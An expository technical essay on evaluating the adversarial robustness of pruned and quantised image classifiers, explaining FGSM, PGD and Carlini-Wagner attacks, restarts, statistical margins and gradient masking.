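# Measuring the adversarial robustness of compressed models: AutoAttack, related attack suites, and why a single attack overstates robustness

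## Robust accuracy and model compression

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that it classifies correctly. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to classify pictures correctly after somebody has altered them to fool it. An adversarial example is a picture that the model puts in the wrong class because of a small change, which can be too faint for a person to notice. Ordinary training gives almost no protection against such changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, reports that a normally trained network had 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.00% under attack.

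Engineers compress many classifiers to run on phones, cameras and other small devices, by deleting weights or storing numbers with fewer bits. Compression usually reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Its effect on robustness is harder to measure, because the practical way to test robustness is to attack the model, and when an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded.

### What the attacker may do

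An adversarial example is only meaningful if the attacker's changes to the image are limited, since otherwise the attacker could replace a cat with a dog. This limit is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker usually wants any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) and sometimes one particular wrong class (a targeted attack).

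For capabilities, write the image as a vector $x$ of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the change as $\delta$, so that the attacked image is $x+\delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$. Researchers mostly measure that size in one of two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The standard case is CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images, attacked in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Each colour value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight steps. The $\ell_2$ norm instead limits the overall size of the change, and its usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker could use all of that to move a single colour value by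 half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by just over two steps. A robustness figure therefore has to be read together with its norm and budget.

These budgets are conventions, and people dispute them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded changes match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That seems right, but it justifies the test only as a way to find fragile models and gives little reason to trust a model that passes.

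The last ingredient is the attacker's knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs, which may be the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, the raw scores that the network assigns to its $C$ classes, or just the class with the highest score. Robustness evaluations normally assume white-box access, following the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

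### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For $n$ images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$,

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\Big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise.

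Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change. One adversarial example within the budget disproves robustness for its image, and anyone can check it by running the model once, but proving robustness requires showing that no permitted change causes an error. Even counting only whole pixel steps, a CIFAR-10 image can have $17^{3072}$ neighbours within 8/255, a number with 3,780 digits. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note.

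An attack is a search for one bad $\delta$ per image. Call the change it settles on $\delta_a(x_i)$. The robust accuracy that people report is

$$R_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c\big(x_i+\delta_a(x_i)\big) = y_i\Big] \;\ge\; R(\varepsilon).$$

The inequality holds for any attack. An attack that breaks an image shows that the model is not robust there, but when an attack fails, the image may be safe or the search may have missed an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues note that when a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Attacks search far more efficiently than random trials do, but they can fail for other reasons, such as gradient masking, where the model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist. A high robust accuracy may therefore come from a strong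 model or from a weak attack, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed suite of attacks run at a single budget cannot distinguish the two.

Running more attacks can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy but never raise it, provided that the evaluator counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack. If 50 of 100 images survive one attack and 52 survive another, but only 45 survive both, robust accuracy is at most 45%. Certified robustness instead uses a mathematical proof to give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is often far below the true value.

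### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and robustness curves

Attacks pose the search in two ways. A fixed-budget attack takes $\varepsilon$ as given and looks for any misclassified point inside it, usually by pushing up a loss function $L$ that is large when the model is wrong:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

with $\theta$ standing for the model's weights. A minimum-norm attack sets no budget and looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

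$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is again only an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model, so the image may be more fragile than the distance suggests.

A minimum-norm attack covers every budget in one run, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each. For example, if an attack finds adversarial examples for five images at distances of 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255, the measured robust accuracy is four in five at a budget of 4/255, three in five at 8/255 and one in five at 16/255. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve.

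Plotting robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$ is useful because two models' curves can cross, and which model looks better then depends on the $\varepsilon$ chosen. The curve can also be used to check the attack. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still high at that budget, the attack is broken.

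### Adversarial training

Adversarial training remains the main way of making a classifier robust. The idea is to train on adversarial examples generated along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

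The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the attacked images. The inner problem can't be solved exactly in practice, so training relies on an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps within the budget. The upper-bound problem therefore affects training too. If the inner attack is weak, the training loss is lower than it should be, and the model may learn to resist little beyond that attack.

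Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. This is the main theoretical reason to worry about compression, which reduces capacity.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

The main reasons to compress a network are to save memory and energy. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) shrank AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 240 MB to 6.9 MB without loss of accuracy. The paper notes that fetching one number from a device's main memory takes about 700 times the energy of an addition. By its estimate, a network with a billion connections running 20 times a second would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, well beyond what a phone can supply.

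Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero by multiplying the weight vector $\theta$ entry by entry with a binary mask $m$, giving $\theta \odot m$. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask. For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) to the weights (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, 0.02) gives (0.8, 0, 0.3, 0), a sparsity of 50%. Han and colleagues kept 11% of AlexNet's 61 million weights, a sparsity of 89%. Finding the best mask is a combinatorial problem with no practical exact solution, so pruning methods use heuristics. The simplest is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values.

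Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a network, while structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, leaving a smaller network that ordinary hardware can run faster. Unstructured pruning needs specialised hardware to yield much speed, but it does less damage at the same sparsity. *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark by Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), therefore tests structured methods at sparsities of 50%, 75% and 90% and unstructured ones at 90%, 95% and 99%.

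Quantisation keeps all the weights and stores each with fewer bits. In the scheme of Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, an integer $q$ represents the real number

$$r = S(q - Z),$$

where $S$ is the step size and $Z$ is the integer that represents zero. Suppose that a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, integers from −127 to 127 and $Z=0$, the step is 1/127, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 38/127, or about 0.299. With 3 bits and integers from −3 to 3, the same weight becomes 1/3. Quantising the weights alone mainly saves storage. To compute in fast integer arithmetic, engineers must also quantise the activations, the intermediate values that the network produces for each input. They can round a finished model (post-training quantisation) or simulate the rounding during training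 so that the weights adjust to it (quantisation-aware training).

Distillation trains a new, smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to move what an ensemble of models had learned into a single model that is easier to deploy.

### Why the compressed model needs its own test

Similar accuracy does not guarantee that a compressed model has the robustness measured on its original, because the two models can still disagree about many images. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared three classifiers with their 8-bit versions. For one of them, ResNet50, accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 70.1%, but only the original classified 1,510 of the images correctly, and only the quantised version classified another 925 correctly. Together, these images made up 8.1% of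 the test set.

Hao and colleagues then built an attack designed to make the two models disagree. With white-box access to both, it fooled the compressed model but not the original on 92.3–97% of images for quantisation and 98–100% for pruning. Ordinary adversarial examples made for the quantised ResNet50 often fooled the original too, so the two models share weaknesses. But an operator who checks only the original can miss an attack on the compressed version that customers have.

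There is no reliable rule for whether compression helps or hurts robustness. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, a review by Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), found that quantisation without adversarial training improved robustness in some studies and reduced it in others. Results for pruning were also split. The two pruning studies with positive results had not used PGD, so weak attacks may explain part of the benefit. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested classifiers of brain signals rather than images. One network's accuracy under PGD was 22–24% at full precision, after half of it was pruned, and after each of two kinds of quantisation.

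### How much of a gap is chance

Compressed models often differ in robust accuracy by only a few percentage points, and part of any difference comes from which images happen to be in the test. Attacks are slow, so evaluators are tempted to use few images. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to run AutoAttack, the standard suite of four attacks, against a single CIFAR-10 model. Some papers still use samples of about a thousand, such as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images.

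Each image either survives or does not, so the standard error of a measured robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out these formulas for language models, but they apply to any right-or-wrong test. Many of the pruned CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark of Piras and colleagues score near 45%. At that level,

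$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{1000}} \approx 0.0157 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{10000}} \approx 0.0050.$$

On 1,000 images the interval runs from about 42% to 48%, and on the full test set from 44% to 46%.

Comparing two models on the same images estimates the gap more precisely than these intervals suggest, because images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The standard error depends on how often the models disagree. If $b$ is the share of images that only the original model classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ is the share that only the compressed model does, the gap is $b-c$ and its standard error is approximately $\sqrt{(b+c-(b-c)^2)/n}$. The table applies this formula to a gap of 2 points, with $b=5\%$ and $c=3\%$.

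| 95% margin, in percentage points | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One robust accuracy of 45% | ±3.1 | ±1.0 |
| Gap of 2 points between two models, separate image samples | ±4.4 | ±1.4 |
| Gap of 2 points between two models, same images, 8% disagreement | ±1.7 | ±0.6 |
| Drop of 2 points when a further attack joins the evaluation of one model | ±0.9 | ±0.3 |

A 2-point gap between two papers' figures is therefore not evidence of a real difference if each paper used its own 1,000 images, but the same gap is probably real if both used the same images. The attack's randomness matters little by comparison. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for each of four models. None of these margins include variation between training runs.

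Testing on more images narrows the interval around $R_a$ but does not correct for a weak attack, so $R_a$ may still be well above $R$. The last row of the table is an exception to the caution about small gaps. If a further attack lowers one model's robust accuracy from 47% to 45% on the same 1,000 images, it has found 20 new adversarial examples, and the earlier figure was too high for that sample. Chance affects only how well the size of the drop generalizes to other images.

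## The baseline attacks: FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that most of the papers they reviewed tested defences only with PGD or weaker versions of it, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The third common baseline, the Carlini-Wagner attack, is a minimum-norm attack.

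All three attacks follow the gradient of a loss. FGSM and PGD normally use cross-entropy, which depends on the probability $p_y$ that the model gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and 2.3 when it gives 10%. A forward pass runs the network on an image to produce the logits. A backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each pixel value.

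### FGSM

FGSM takes a single step that uses the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as linear around the image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x$, then $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Each $\delta_i$ can range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sign of $g_i$. The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. For a CIFAR-10 image this sum has 3,072 terms, so many tiny changes to the image can add up to a large change in the loss.

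FGSM finds the exact worst-case change for logistic regression, a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide at the edge of the budget. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM against an ImageNet classifier. The smallest budget they tried halved the model's accuracy, which then stayed about the same until the budget reached 32/255. FGSM always moves the full distance, so it can overshoot an adversarial example that lies closer. Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was not designed as a strong test of robustness, and they advise against using it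 alone.

### PGD

Kurakin and colleagues improved on FGSM by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, is the same procedure from a random starting point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest permitted one. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips each pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1.

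Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. Its permitted range is 92 to 108. If the random start adds 7, the attack begins at 107.

1. The gradient for this pixel is positive. The step leads to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108.
2. The other pixels have moved as well, and the gradient for this one is now negative. The step leads to 106, which is within the range, so the projection leaves it there.

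FGSM would have moved the same pixel from 100 to either 92 or 108 in a single step. Both attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.001 moves its pixel as far as an entry of 10, and an entry of exactly zero doesn't move it.

In the $\ell_2$ norm, the projection scales any change longer than $\varepsilon$ down to length $\varepsilon$. If the change has length 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, it multiplies every entry by 5/6. Papers define the step itself differently. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) divides the gradient by its length, so each step covers a distance $\alpha$ before projection. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2022) uses the raw gradient, so a model with tiny gradients gets tiny steps.

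The random start matters because PGD climbs towards a nearby peak of the loss, which may not be high enough to cause an error. Evaluators can therefore repeat it from several starting points, treating each run as a separate attack. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST model at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in this way:

| Robust accuracy under PGD | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
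| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

FGSM left the same model at 95.6%.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out to find the smallest change that causes an error. Gradient descent can't handle that condition directly, because the predicted class changes in a jump. They replaced it with a margin loss that falls smoothly as the image approaches another class. In its untargeted form, for an attacked image $x'$,

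$$g(x') = \max\Big(f_y(x') - \max_{i\ne y} f_i(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the best wrong class has 3, the margin loss is 2. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the correct one's before the loss stops falling. With the usual $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops at zero, so making the model more confident in its mistake doesn't reduce it further. Carlini and Wagner's experiments were targeted, so they used the gap between the target class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

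The attack then minimises the squared size of the change and the margin loss together:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, g(x+\delta).$$

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates, which differed by a factor of three in the quality of the adversarial examples they produced. Cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, performed worst. They attribute this to probabilities changing very little near the original image but steeply near the boundary between classes. For one such loss, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. Any $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

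**Keeping pixels valid.** The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Instead of clipping, Carlini and Wagner wrote the image in terms of a new variable $w$ and optimised that:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big).$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid pixel value: $w=0$ gives 0.5 and $w=2$ gives 0.982. This lets the attack use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Clipping would disrupt these updates.

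The right constant $c$ for the Carlini-Wagner attack differs from image to image. Suppose that only the distance $d$ along one direction matters and that the margin is $2-4d$, so the class changes at $d=0.5$. The attack minimises $d^2 + c\max(2-4d, 0)$. With $c=0.1$ the minimum is at $d=0.2$, and the attack fails because moving further would increase $d^2$ by more than it would reduce the second term. The minimum reaches $d=0.5$ once $c$ is at least 0.25. A larger $c$ does no harm in this simple case, but in a real network it makes the first steps move towards the easiest error and miss closer ones. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of losses they ran 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 Adam steps in each. They also suggest starting from several random points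 near the image.

The $\ell_\infty$ version needs a further change because the norm depends only on the largest entry of $\delta$. Gradient descent reduces that entry while others grow, and can oscillate without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry that exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which starts at 1 and is lowered by 10% each time the attack gets all entries below it.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack. It also broke defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the improvement was much smaller. For randomly chosen target classes, the average distance was 0.013, against 0.014 for the basic iterative method, which was about ten times faster. This helps explain why Carlini and colleagues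 later recommended starting with Carlini-Wagner for $\ell_2$ and with PGD for $\ell_\infty$.

### The other attack called "CW"

Many results tables have a row labelled "CW" that doesn't refer to this attack. Mądry and colleagues, for example, put the Carlini-Wagner loss inside PGD. The attack keeps its fixed budget, its sign steps and its projection, but maximises

$$\max_{i\ne y} f_i(x') - f_y(x')$$

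in place of cross-entropy. This quantity is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. There is no search for the smallest change, no $\tanh$ and no constant $c$. A row that gives an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a few dozen steps is almost certainly this variant.

Which loss works better depends on the model. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 46.8% with 30 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss and 45.8% with 20 steps on cross-entropy. Croce and Hein compared the two losses on 43 models, using PGD with momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. An evaluator who runs only cross-entropy may therefore overstate robust accuracy by several points, and switching the loss takes no more computation per step.

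The sample code for the Carlini-Wagner attack in *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a popular library, fixes the constant $c$ at 1 and runs 100 steps, without searching over $c$. On Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network, values of $c$ above 1 always produced an adversarial example, but not the closest one. Measuring robustness by a more distant example makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Choices and costs

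The compute that attacks use is easiest to compare by counting forward and backward passes, since running times depend on hardware and batch size. Each gradient step normally takes one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack | What the evaluator chooses | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Loss | 2 |
| PGD | Loss, step size, steps, random start, number of starts | 2 × steps × starts: 40 for 20 steps and one start |
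| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | The same, and sometimes $\kappa$ | 2 × steps × starts: 60 for 30 steps and one start |
| Carlini-Wagner | $\kappa$, Adam's step size, steps, rounds of search over $c$, number of starts | 2 × steps × rounds × starts: 400,000 for 10,000 steps, 20 rounds and one start |

At these settings, Carlini-Wagner takes as many passes on a single image as 20-step PGD takes on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Much of that work is optional, since Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

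However, Carlini-Wagner does poorly when the evaluator allows it too few passes through the model. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image and scored it by how close it came to the smallest changes that any of the tested attacks found, with 100% meaning a perfect match. On CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the basic iterative method scored 94.6%, while two libraries' versions of Carlini-Wagner scored 62.5%. Some implementations also compute two gradients per step when one would be enough, so they use up their passes faster. Newer minimum-norm attacks get much better results from the same number of passes.

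The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each pixel's permitted range is 16/255 wide. Mądry and colleagues trained against 7 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 14/255, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the range can't reach the other. Their 20-step test can cover 40/255, enough to cross the range and turn back. If the steps are very large, the attack keeps jumping between the edges. Croce and Hein found that the choice of a fixed step size strongly affects the result, so they developed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically.

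### Why PGD became the default, and how to read "PGD-20"

PGD takes little compute, works on many models and suits the fixed budgets that most benchmarks use. Mądry and colleagues also argued that it was about as strong as a gradient attack could be. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated peaks, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that uses only gradients of the loss, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist.

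The evidence for this was fairly thin. Even when losses are similar, a slightly higher peak can cause an error if the image is close to the boundary between classes. Later tests found gains from restarts that the conjecture gives little reason to expect. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack ran for 100 steps without restarts. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, it fell to 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

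The number in "PGD-20" is the number of steps. The label omits the budget, step size, loss and number of starts, each of which can change the result. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked a network with binary weights and activations using 20 steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 78.01% with one start and 59.26% with 20 starts. A paper could label either figure "PGD-20", although the second attack used 20 times as many passes. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) uses the same budget with 50 steps of 1/255 and 10 restarts, which takes about 1,000 passes per image, compared with 40 for the single-start attack.

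More steps don't necessarily make an attack stronger either. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, and that for most step sizes it levels off too low. Implementations also differ in ways their labels don't show. Cinà and colleagues note that many return the image from the last step, even when an earlier step produced a better adversarial example.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting every setting, trying at least 10 random starts and checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't produce more errors. The doubling test isn't enough on its own, as the pre-training result shows. Extra steps made almost no difference to that model, so it would probably have passed, but restarts found adversarial examples that the longer run had missed.

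## Why a single attack misses adversarial examples

An attack usually fails on a fragile model for one of two reasons. The attacker may have searched badly, with the wrong step size, too few steps or too few starting points, or the gradients may have given no useful direction, which is called gradient masking. More computation usually fixes a bad search, but it may not help at all when gradients are masked. In that case, the attacker has to change the loss, estimate the gradient differently or use an attack that needs no gradient.

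### Badly run searches

PGD with a fixed step size can miss an adversarial example by stepping over it. Suppose the model makes an error only when a certain pixel has moved by about 3/255, and the attack takes steps of 2/255. Starting from zero, the pixel moves to 2/255, then 4/255, then back to 2/255, and keeps alternating between the two no matter how many steps the evaluator runs. Smaller steps would land closer to 3/255, but an attack that uses them tends to climb to the nearest peak of the loss and stay there.

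The best step size for PGD differs between models. Croce and Hein ran PGD on cross-entropy with 100 steps and five starts. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ gave the stronger attack, with a robust accuracy of 44.83% compared with 46.46% for $2\varepsilon$. On a model by Kim and Wang, $2\varepsilon$ was stronger, with a robust accuracy of 51.29% compared with 58.24% for $\varepsilon/4$. An evaluator who tuned the step size on the first model and reused it on the second would have overstated robustness by about 7 points. A step of $2\varepsilon$ can move a pixel across its whole permitted range. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps turn PGD into a kind of informed random search, which works better when the loss surface is too irregular for gradient ascent.

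*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) showed how much tuning and restarts can matter. Mosbach and colleagues tested two defences that require little computation, both from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. They attacked 1,000 MNIST digits at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, first with PGD's default settings and then with more steps, each about 20 times larger.

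| Robust accuracy on MNIST | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing, which needs no adversarial training, looks like a fairly good defence under the attack's default settings but has almost no robustness under the strongest ones.

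The last column shows why restarts help. If a single random start succeeds with probability $q$, then at least one of $r$ independent starts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^r$. If only one start in a thousand works on an image, a single run almost always fails, while 1,000 runs find an error 63% of the time and 10,000 runs find one 99.995% of the time. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual images and found that the attack caused an error on some of them only from a good starting point. However, the strongest setting takes 4 million passes per image, ten times as many as Carlini-Wagner with 20 rounds of 10,000 steps.

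Adversarial logit pairing, which pairs each clean image with an attacked version of it, held up better, with 88.9% accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attack. It did worse on the larger images of ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy there, but Mosbach and colleagues cite later work by Engstrom and colleagues that reduced an ImageNet model trained this way to 0.6%.

The boundary between a bad search and gradient masking isn't sharp. Mosbach and colleagues count their results as masking because the two low-compute defences fill the loss surface with small peaks. But the gradients on that surface are correct and only fail to show the wider direction in which the loss rises, so an attack can compensate by starting from enough points. Restarts help much less when the computed gradient is zero.

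### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Cross-entropy, the usual loss in PGD, can give a gradient of zero on a perfectly ordinary network. Written in terms of the logits, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -f_y(x) + \log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x f_i.$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1-p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the gradient becomes

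$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x f_i - \nabla_x f_y\big).$$

Each term points in the direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the correct one, as the attacker wants, but it is weighted by $p_i$, the probability the model gives to that wrong class. The gradient is therefore very small when the model is very confident in the correct class.

With a single wrong class, the weight depends only on the logit margin $m = f_y - f_i$:

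$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

As the margin grows, the gradient changes in two stages, because computers store numbers close to 0 more finely than numbers close to 1. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits and has no value between 0.99999994 and 1, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. The format stores an exponent separately, which lets it hold numbers down to about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so $p_i$ becomes zero only at a margin of about 104.

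| Margin | True $p_i$ | Stored $p_y$ | Stored $p_i$ | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | Essentially correct |
| 20 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | 1 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | Correct class's part missing |
| 110 | $1.7\times10^{-48}$ | 1 | 0 | Zero |

At a margin of 5, the gradient is small but accurate, and its size doesn't matter to PGD's sign steps.

At a margin of 20, $p_y - 1$ comes out as zero and the term containing $\nabla_x f_y$ disappears. The remaining term, $p_i\nabla_x f_i$, is tiny but still has a sign, so PGD keeps moving, possibly in the wrong direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one unit raises the wrong class's logit by 1 and the correct class's logit by 3. The attacker should darken the pixel, since $1-3$ is negative. But the computed gradient includes only the wrong class's term, so PGD brightens the pixel.

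At a margin of 110, both terms are zero, so the attack returns the image it started with, whether it takes twenty steps or a thousand. A random start helps only if it lands where the margin is smaller.

### The logit rescaling test

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so the model makes the same decision on every image and is exactly as robust as before. But the margins grow by the same factor. If the logits are 22 times larger, a margin of 5 becomes 110, and an attack that maximizes cross-entropy has no gradient to follow.

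Croce and Hein tested the reverse on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss against 1,000 images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD's robustness estimate far more accurate.

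On the full test set, the model's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with the logits left at their original scale, reduced this only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have reported nearly twice the robust accuracy measured with the ensemble.

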